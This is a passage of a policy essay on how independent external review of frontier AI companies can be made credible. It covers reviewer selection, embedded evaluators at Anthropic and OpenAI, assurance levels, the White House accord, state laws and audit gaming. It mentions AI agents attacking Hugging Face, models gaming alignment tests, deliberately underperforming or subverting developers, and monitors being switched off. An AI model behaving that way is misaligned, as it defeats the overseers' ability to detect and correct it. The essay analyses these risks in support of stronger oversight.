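Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though a few extreme readings inflate that figure, and capping them reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up mainly where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was small.

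Because Duflo and colleagues made all the changes at once, they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that the bonus mattered, since reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new rules just as the bonus began. They also think the changes depend on one another, because a fixed fee from a pool does little if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor, or if auditors are randomly assigned but the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Two years was also too short to learn whether the auditors and the colleges would eventually start colluding.

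### What a company gains by choosing

Suppose an unsafe AI company can approach five reviewers, each of whom would wrongly pass it 20% of the time, and it publishes only a pass. The chance that all five fail it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Its chance of obtaining at least one pass is therefore:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

This assumes the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they all shared the same blind spots, the company's chance would stay at 20% however many it approached.

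A pass should persuade readers much less if the company could try several reviewers and hide the failures. Suppose half of all companies are unsafe, and a reviewer passes 90% of safe companies and 20% of unsafe ones. A pass from a single reviewer whom the company could not choose raises the chance that the company is safe from 50% to 82%. If every company can try five reviewers and hide the failures, a pass raises it only to 60%. But if companies had to publish all five verdicts and the majority decided, an unsafe company would pass only about 6% of the time. Five equally accurate reviewers could therefore be much less useful when the company controls which verdicts are published.

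A company that knows the reviewers' reputations can improve its odds of passing without hiding anything. If four of the five reviewers would wrongly pass an unsafe company 10% of the time and the fifth would do so 60% of the time, the company can hire the fifth and publish whatever comes back. Drawing the reviewer by lot would cut an unsafe company's chance of passing from 60% to 20%, the average across the five.

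Drug companies left some trials unpublished, and medical journals responded by requiring researchers to register trials in advance. AI companies could likewise register each outside review before it starts, so that readers would notice if a report never appeared.

### What carries over to AI

The central lesson from Gujarat probably carries over, since it concerns how people behave when their next contract depends on pleasing the client. The remedies are harder to transfer. The experiment had 42 audit firms available in its first year, but only a handful of organisations can judge whether a frontier model has hidden goals, and they would have perhaps half a dozen frontier developers to examine. Choosing reviewers by lottery offers limited protection when there are three or four candidates who all know one another.

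Duflo and colleagues expected differences of this kind. They suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. They also note that reputation can be a stronger incentive when there are few auditors, because each has more to lose from a scandal. But they add that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without a regulator watching.

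Re-checking is the hardest part to copy, because a second team can measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will sabotage its successor. A partial substitute is to plant errors and see whether the reviewer finds them. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A funder could put a false statement in a risk report, or give reviewers a model trained to misbehave, and base part of their pay on what they caught. A reviewer who missed the planted faults would lose a good deal of credibility.

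The law also required Gujarat's plants to submit audits, but about 30% submitted none in a given year. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose to give their current evaluators access.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to embedded evaluators and lets them publish their reasoning and conclusions. In October 2026, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

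The publication terms had improved quickly. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August risk report, Anthropic could have blocked the review, though it didn't. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that under the new arrangement Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. It can still demand redactions, but METR may reveal that something was redacted and whether a finding depended heavily on it. That right proved useful within weeks, when Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Such redactions can remove the evidence that would have convinced a sceptic of METR's conclusions.

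Anthropic also still decides which evaluators come in and how long they stay. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is badly misleading, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

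Gyges also disputes METR's independence, citing METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

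METR deserves some credit for volunteering this information, and its record since then is evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it. In November it said Anthropic might already have crossed a warning threshold that the company thought it hadn't reached. But telling friends to stop a launch is harder than telling them their argument is weak.

The consulting firm Accenture raises different doubts. In September Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly. When it announced the arrangement, it said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

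On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says an evaluator shouldn't belong to a frontier company, do other significant business with it or accept pay that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. A month later, Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it meets this standard, since $200 million a year is small next to its annual revenue of about $70 billion. But because it uses Claude so heavily, it has little to gain from reporting publicly that Claude is dangerous.

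Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's fee, but it has commercial reasons to want Claude to succeed. METR has much less money at stake but much more to lose if Anthropic cuts off its access. Hiring both gives a company some protection because their incentives differ, provided both can publish and readers can see where they disagree. The AI Evaluator Forum also asks for this.

Outside commentators have doubts about the whole arrangement. In October, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Of the five parts of independence, publication has improved most so far, and the choice of reviewer has changed least. Anthropic's policy at least requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the reviewer of a risk report, which is more than OpenAI has offered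 for its evaluators.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks all four are good choices but that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each assessor gets only the access OpenAI thinks its project needs.

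OpenAI has kept more control over what reviewers examine than over what they conclude. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase doesn't cover any other runs. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not tried to subvert them inside the company.

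Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims that developers make about safety. This gives evaluators something definite to refute, but it also lets a developer steer them by choosing what to claim. Evaluators therefore need the right to also test claims that the developer would rather not make.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish anything based on them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and describe how the refusal limits its conclusions.

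Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week, and the logs are incomplete. If OpenAI won't confirm this, the public will learn only that it refused to confirm something. OpenAI has a reasonable case for the rule, because casual remarks can be wrong or out of date. But the rule gives the company most control when staff know something the documents don't show, which is when they are most useful to an evaluator.

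Goodfire's role is less like an audit, because it will study what happens inside models during training mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy, but an evaluator's owners may still be influenced by the possibility of a higher offer from the company it evaluates.

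### Donors, friends and fear of signing

METR avoids the most obvious conflict. As of 2025 it relied mainly on donations and said it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies had given it free access to models and computing credits. But donations can also create ties, because a few people provide much of the money for AI safety work. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest funders. Anthropic's founders plan to give away most of their stock, and some of that money may well go to safety groups. So a non-profit that takes no money from Anthropic could still hope for donations that depend on Anthropic's share price.

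People also move between these organisations. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, had earlier helped METR develop the idea of such policies, so METR is judging a practice it helped invent. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and former insiders often know best where to look for problems. But METR's reports should list these connections beside their conclusions.

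Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, has said that some groups feared signing criticism of Anthropic. Hendrycks had an interest in explaining why some names were missing, and some groups may have disagreed with the statement. His claim is still plausible, because a group could lose access, future donations or goodwill by signing and would gain very little. Bias of this kind is harder to detect than bias in a mild published report, because a group that keeps quiet leaves almost no evidence. A journalist could test Hendrycks's claim by asking the groups in confidence.

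### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Independence also depends on the people inside a company who talk to the reviewer. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

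Korbak wrote on X that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

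OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that OpenAI gave no further specifics.

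Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have told METR something that OpenAI's policy forbade. To judge, an outsider would need the policy, the messages and examples of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff outside the safety teams. METR is an obvious witness because it presumably knows what it received, but it needs OpenAI's cooperation for its next assessments and could put that at risk by taking sides.

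The dismissals may discourage other staff whichever account is right. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been integral to working at OpenAI. If ten employees know about a serious problem and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to a reviewer, the reviewer will hear about it 89% of the time. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5%, the figure falls to 40%. The reviewer would have the same contract and access to documents as before, and probably wouldn't know anything had changed.

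A company needs some control over what its staff disclose, because a researcher who could send anything to anyone might expose customers' data or help a rival. OpenAI could have reduced the damage by letting somebody outside management, such as the foundation's safety committee, examine the evidence and publish a finding on whether the policy was clear and the punishment consistent.

### Remedies and their costs

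Random assignment would be the most effective way to stop companies from picking lenient reviewers. An outside body could keep a list of qualified teams and assign two of them to each company by lot, for perhaps three years. The company could object to a particular conflict of interest but couldn't choose a replacement. Companies would worry that a team moving from OpenAI to Google would take secrets with it, and long terms and strict confidentiality rules would only partly ease that worry. A lottery also can't help if every team on the list has the same friends or the same mistaken theory of how AI could go wrong.

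Pooled fees keep a reviewer's income from depending on any particular company. Each developer might pay into a fund according to how much computing power it uses, and the fund would pay all reviewers at a rate high enough to cover thorough work. But if the companies appoint the fund's managers, they are still choosing their reviewers as a group.

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed decisions about social media posts, has dealt with some of these problems. A founding member writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that Meta chose many of the first members but the board now recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. The writer says this hasn't compromised the board, though a member is not the best judge of that. For AI, the writer still recommends an industry-wide fund and independently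 appointed reviewers. Meta's experience suggests that a company can stop choosing its reviewers after a few years, even if it keeps paying for them.

Government evaluators such as UK AISI don't depend on a company's fees or its donors, so they are freer to offend it. But a government may want a company's investment or help with defence, or may want to punish the company for something else. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Just Security reports that some commentators saw this as political retaliation. A company could reasonably fear an evaluator that answers to such a department. Putting the evaluator under a separate agency, with a fixed budget and published methods, would help.

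Protected contact with staff takes fewer resources than any of these and could begin at once. A company would promise to let employees speak to the reviewer privately, without a manager's permission, and not to punish them for what they tell the reviewer. The reviewer would keep trade secrets and names confidential and look for corroboration before publishing, since an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. Anthropic has already done part of this by letting employees share confidential information with METR's incident investigators. OpenAI could go further by letting Apollo publish the substance of what several employees independently say, marked as unconfirmed, whether or not the company attests to it.

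A regular schedule would also protect publication. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. A fixed date would make it harder for a company to delay bad news until after a release.

### Whether independent reviewers know enough

The obvious objection is that the most independent reviewers may know the least. Someone with no friends, former colleagues or professional interest in frontier AI could easily mistake a well-organised presentation for a sound safety argument. Reviewers without close access to the company's systems can also miss problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out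 that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which an outsider can't see by testing the model. Apollo now works as an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if people accept this argument, but the argument is still good.

Expertise and access don't guarantee a useful review either. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatable tests would let a team more distant from the developer check the work of a closer one, as the engineering colleges re-checked the auditors' work in Gujarat.

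That experiment suggests how to address much of the objection. The auditors under the new rules were ordinary members of the industry, and some were still working for other plants under the old rules. They became more truthful when someone other than the plant assigned them, paid them properly and checked a sample of their work. METR's staff could likewise keep their desks and friendships at Anthropic while someone other than Anthropic decided whether they stayed.

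## Access, levels of assurance and the power to act on findings

A reviewer whom Anthropic couldn't dismiss would still learn little if the company showed them only its public chatbot. Most outside testing hasn't gone much deeper. Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, and finds that developers did 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators kept appearing, and some took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

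### What each kind of access can show

Anyone with an account can test how a released model behaves and put the same questions to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. This is the only kind of access outsiders have to all the big developers on equal terms, so it is useful for comparing them. Such comparisons can support a claim like CA23's that Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in ordinary, observable ways. But a tester who asks for help with a biological weapon and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The tester also can't assess models that the company uses only internally.

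Developers can also give a reviewer the model without its safeguards, either by switching off the filters or by supplying a version trained to comply with any request. The reviewer then learns what a criminal could do after getting round the safeguards or stealing the model. Comparing this version with the public one also shows how much difference the developer's care makes, which is the second premise of the argument for staying at the frontier. If the stripped model can help someone make a weapon and the public one reliably can't, the safeguards substantially reduce the risk from public use. Two companies could have very different filters even if their underlying models are equally dangerous.

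A model's internals are its weights (the numbers set during training) and the activations those weights produce when the model runs. Studying them can help a reviewer notice when a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. Companies also report scores on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests. A reviewer with training records that show what was rewarded has a better chance of finding out.

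Access should also cover records of computing use, which may be the most neglected evidence about stewardship. They could show how much of its computing power a company gives to safety research and whether it has run large, undisclosed training jobs. They could have settled whether OpenAI gave its superintelligence team the 20% of computing power it had promised. They would also show how much computing power a company uses to get AI to improve AI, which is relevant to the fifth premise, that taking part doesn't add more risk than it removes.

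Internal documents are the best source on whether a company takes the care it claims to. They include unredacted safety cases, release checklists, incident reports and minutes of decisions. A reviewer could use them to work out when Anthropic's Mythos models were ready for release, or what OpenAI's staff said for and against shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. But staff write such documents with some idea of who will read them, so a reviewer also needs to talk to the staff. Interviews show how people make decisions in practice and who can block a launch. An engineer may also mention a document that the reviewer didn't know to ask for.

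All of this evidence goes out of date. A company can loosen a filter or give a model a new tool a week after the reviewer leaves, and either change can make a favourable report misleading. Continuous monitoring addresses this by alerting the reviewer when something important changes, such as the start of a major training run. It would also show what a company does in the two weeks after a rival releases something better, when it is under the most pressure to be less careful. GovAI suggests that evaluators inside a company could eventually check whether it keeps a promise to slow down.

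### What it costs to let reviewers in

Companies have good reasons to be nervous about giving outsiders access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen. Every additional person with access is another possible source of leaks. Privacy law protects some training data, and export controls may restrict what foreign reviewers can see. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts and drew up a matrix of the risks of each type of access.

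The stewardship claim makes leaks more serious than in most industries. If Anthropic is right that careless developers are the main danger, an auditor who leaked Anthropic's methods to one of them would make the world less safe, as well as costing Anthropic money.

The size of the added risk depends on how access is arranged. Anthropic already shows its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, so letting six evaluators read one adds at most 3% to the number of readers. A bigger worry is that an evaluator will later work at OpenAI or Google. Companies can reduce that risk with vetting and a waiting period between assignments. GovAI argues that on-site review can be safer than remote access because the company controls the room and equipment and can limit what reviewers take away. Companies considering a merger similarly let a small, separate team read each other's secrets.

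Software may eventually let a reviewer test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the tests to the company. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Some information will still be too sensitive to share. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

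### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence, so an assurance level indicates how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting what the company told or showed the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Some of the co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could win business from the idea, but the scale also reflects poorly on what such groups have achieved so far.

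| Level | Typical length | What the company opens up | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Samples of training logs, computing records, full safety cases, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
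| AAL-3, high | Years | The internals of every model, and any decision, record or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, the chips themselves and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The paper describes the costs as very uncertain, but none of them is large for a company of Anthropic's size. Secrecy and a shortage of qualified people are much bigger obstacles.

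At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests on one system and read what the company gives them. After three weeks, they might report that they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is enough to catch an obvious dangerous ability or an obvious gap between a company's policy and its paperwork. The auditors still take the company's word that it trained the model as described, that staff follow the written procedures, and that it has no undisclosed model that is more dangerous.

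AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the model they are examining is the one customers use, and check whether a particular release went through the required steps. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they have to assume that their samples are typical. If a company runs 40 versions of its models and one has a dangerous fault, an auditor who picks ten at random has a 25% chance of including the faulty one. The chance could be far lower if the company suggests which ten to examine.

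An AAL-3 audit covers everything a company does. Several audit teams, paid by someone other than the company, stay for years and watch major decisions as the company makes them. By accounting for the company's computing power, they can detect large training runs it has hidden. They still trust that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The authors concede that someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

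AAL-4 is for that sceptic. It borrows from arms control and assumes that the company is trying to deceive its inspectors. Teams with no connection to one another verify the same facts, inspectors take some chips apart to look for tampering, and employees can earn a reward for revealing hidden computing power. Inspectors must still trust that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues think that verifying an agreement between the United States and China might require this level. The joint pause that Anthropic said in June it would support might also require AAL-4, and therefore methods that don't yet exist, because developers in several countries would have to believe that the others had stopped.

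In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. METR's work at Anthropic has since gone further. METR staff have read the private version of a risk report, seen extensive internal data and worked on site. That is much of the access AAL-2 requires. But METR's published reviews each cover a particular danger, such as automated research, while AAL-2 also covers the company's broader practices. A fair grade for Anthropic would be between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

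OpenAI's new agreements may bring it close to the same point, though its earlier arrangement didn't. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on site. GovAI reports that they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant infrastructure, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Google and Meta have given METR access for a pilot study, which falls short of AAL-2.

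Auditors at the two lower levels are unlikely to detect deliberate deception. Today's reviews can therefore reassure someone who thinks Anthropic or OpenAI is honest but might make mistakes. They can do much less for someone who thinks the company would lie, and many of the people asking for proof suspect it would.

A high level of assurance also can't make up for weak science. Cotra worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to seize control. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company ran its alignment tests as described, even if the tests were worthless.

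### Whether companies change anything afterwards

Outside testers have published findings about frontier models for years, so there is a record of how companies responded. Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined that record in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation groups from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 of these as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that could matter for safety by the standards of the developers' own frameworks.

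The researchers then examined the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. For each, they searched for a public response by the company that was specific, proportionate to the problem and explicitly linked to the finding. Changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access all counted. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

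Companies may have acted on more than 14% of the findings, because a company that quietly retrained its model, or fixed the fault without crediting the tester, would count as not responding. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154, the true share of findings with a response would be 57%. Public records don't show how often this happened. Casper isn't a neutral party, since he has also co-written proposals for stronger outside scrutiny, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, but fixing the criteria in advance limits how much that could have affected the count.

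But the silence is a problem for a company that wants the public to trust it. The company could acknowledge a tester's finding and describe the repair in a paragraph, which would give outsiders some of the evidence about its conduct that they now lack. The study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and checking the repairs, like those regulators use for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

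Such procedures might matter more than better access. To use invented numbers, if a reviewer with deep access spots 80% of serious faults and the company fixes a quarter of those, it fixes only 20% of all serious faults. If a reviewer with less access spots 40% and the company fixes nine-tenths of those, it fixes 36%.

GovAI suggests a procedure for handling recommendations from evaluators who work inside a company. A named senior employee would be accountable for reviewing each one. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and later perhaps to a government. The company could reject every recommendation, but it would have to publish which ones it intends to adopt and report on its progress.

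### The White House accord

Until recently, developers agreed to outside review mostly on their own terms. In the safety frameworks that GovAI quotes, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee. The committee receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes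 the problems the auditors find.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves open turning the steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

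In early December the companies agreed on a set of dates. By 31 December, each is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its commitment on auditing just by signing a contract by 31 December.

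The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditor arrives a month before the company must have the standards that the auditor will check. That gives a good auditor a chance to ask for stronger standards, but an auditor who helps write them will later be judging their own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the broader criticism that the accord leaves open who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise, one by hiring a demanding team with wide access and the other by hiring a firm that agreed to a narrow scope and had helped design the controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments, and she would profit from stricter rules about who may do them. She is still right about the gap, because nothing in the accord would stop Anthropic from counting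 Accenture, a major user of Claude, as its independent auditor.

To remedy this, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors. It would set standards with the government's approval and could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Until something like it exists, each company and its lawyers will decide what counts as "independent".

In the accord's favour, it got Meta and xAI to promise outside audits on the same timetable as Anthropic and OpenAI, which no American law has yet done.

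### Laws and bills

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed in September, voluntary | Hire an auditor by 31 December |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No compulsory annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual audit from 2028 |
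| EU code of practice | Published, voluntary to sign | Qualified independent evaluators test models |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed | None unless Congress passes it |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Shared with congressional offices | None unless Congress passes it |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, explains the approach that California's law follows. The state trusts developers to decide how to manage risk and to disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework.

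That makes a company's promises enforceable, which is a real improvement on the accord. But Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, so the fine alone won't deter it, although the publicity of a lawsuit might. The law also gives a developer a reason to promise less in its framework, because it can be fined for breaking any promise it makes there. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and want California to strengthen the system of outside assessment around it.

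New York's version sets a shorter deadline. The Paypers, a financial news site, reported in November that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that a first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditor examines a developer's "compliance with the requirements of this Section", in the wording quoted by GovAI. Finding a breach would presumably give the state grounds to act. But a developer can meet the law's requirements, such as publishing a framework, while taking risks that most people would reject. The first audits are also more than a year away, which is a long time in a field where Anthropic's August risk report already looked dated by the autumn.

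The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, so a company can give an evaluator little access and still argue that it has complied. A developer can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. At Anthropic's current revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

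None of the three state laws gives an auditor the power to stop a release. A federal law could, but there isn't one yet. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in September in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. OpenAI could easily withdraw that support while Congress is still deciding what the bill will contain, so it is weak evidence that the company would accept outside control. If Nathan Calvin is right, Anthropic's draft would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei's November essay, which is not draft legislation, goes much further than Anthropic's draft.

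Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, which modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation, but American stockbrokers who deal with the public must belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI version with the same powers could act on a bad finding within days, but if membership were optional, a developer that disliked a finding could leave.

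### Compliance and comparison

Most of these measures are better at testing whether a company follows rules than whether the world is safer with that company in the lead. Suppose one developer promises ten safeguards and implements nine, while another promises three and implements all three. A compliance auditor would report a breach at the first company and none at the second. Someone who relied on those reports to decide which company to trust with transformative AI would choose the second, even though the first has three times as many safeguards in place.

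Auditors can avoid this by holding every company to the same standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge each developer against the industry's best practices as well as its own policies, which would at least give them a common standard. METR's pilot study of four developers came closest to this, but it covered only one kind of danger. The accord offers a better opportunity than any of the laws, because six companies are hiring auditors in the same month. If the White House task force asked all of the auditors to answer the same dozen questions and publish the answers side by side, outsiders could begin to compare the companies fairly. They would still need to read the answers carefully, because a company that looks harder for problems will usually find more.

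A comparison like that would test whether Anthropic takes more care than OpenAI or Google, but not whether its presence makes them more careful or more reckless. An auditor couldn't determine that from Anthropic's own files either, because most of the evidence is in its rivals' records. If Google brought a launch forward because of a new Claude model, or copied a safeguard because recruits kept asking about it, somebody at Google probably wrote that down. An auditor with access to several developers' planning documents could look for such cases, but neither the accord nor any of the state laws calls for this.

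## How scrutiny gets gamed or becomes box-ticking

An auditor who read Google's and Anthropic's planning documents could learn a great deal the first time. By the second year, staff at both companies would know what the auditor looks for. Some would respond by making their systems safer, and others would find it easier to make them look safer. Audits fail in four main ways:

- people improve the score without improving safety
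- the company or the auditor narrows the question until the company can pass
- staff produce documents that nobody uses to decide anything
- the company rewrites the standard when it starts to bind

Only the crudest versions involve lying.

### When the score becomes the goal

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, noticed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them to control the economy. The general version, Goodhart's law, is that once people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop measuring what they chose it to measure.

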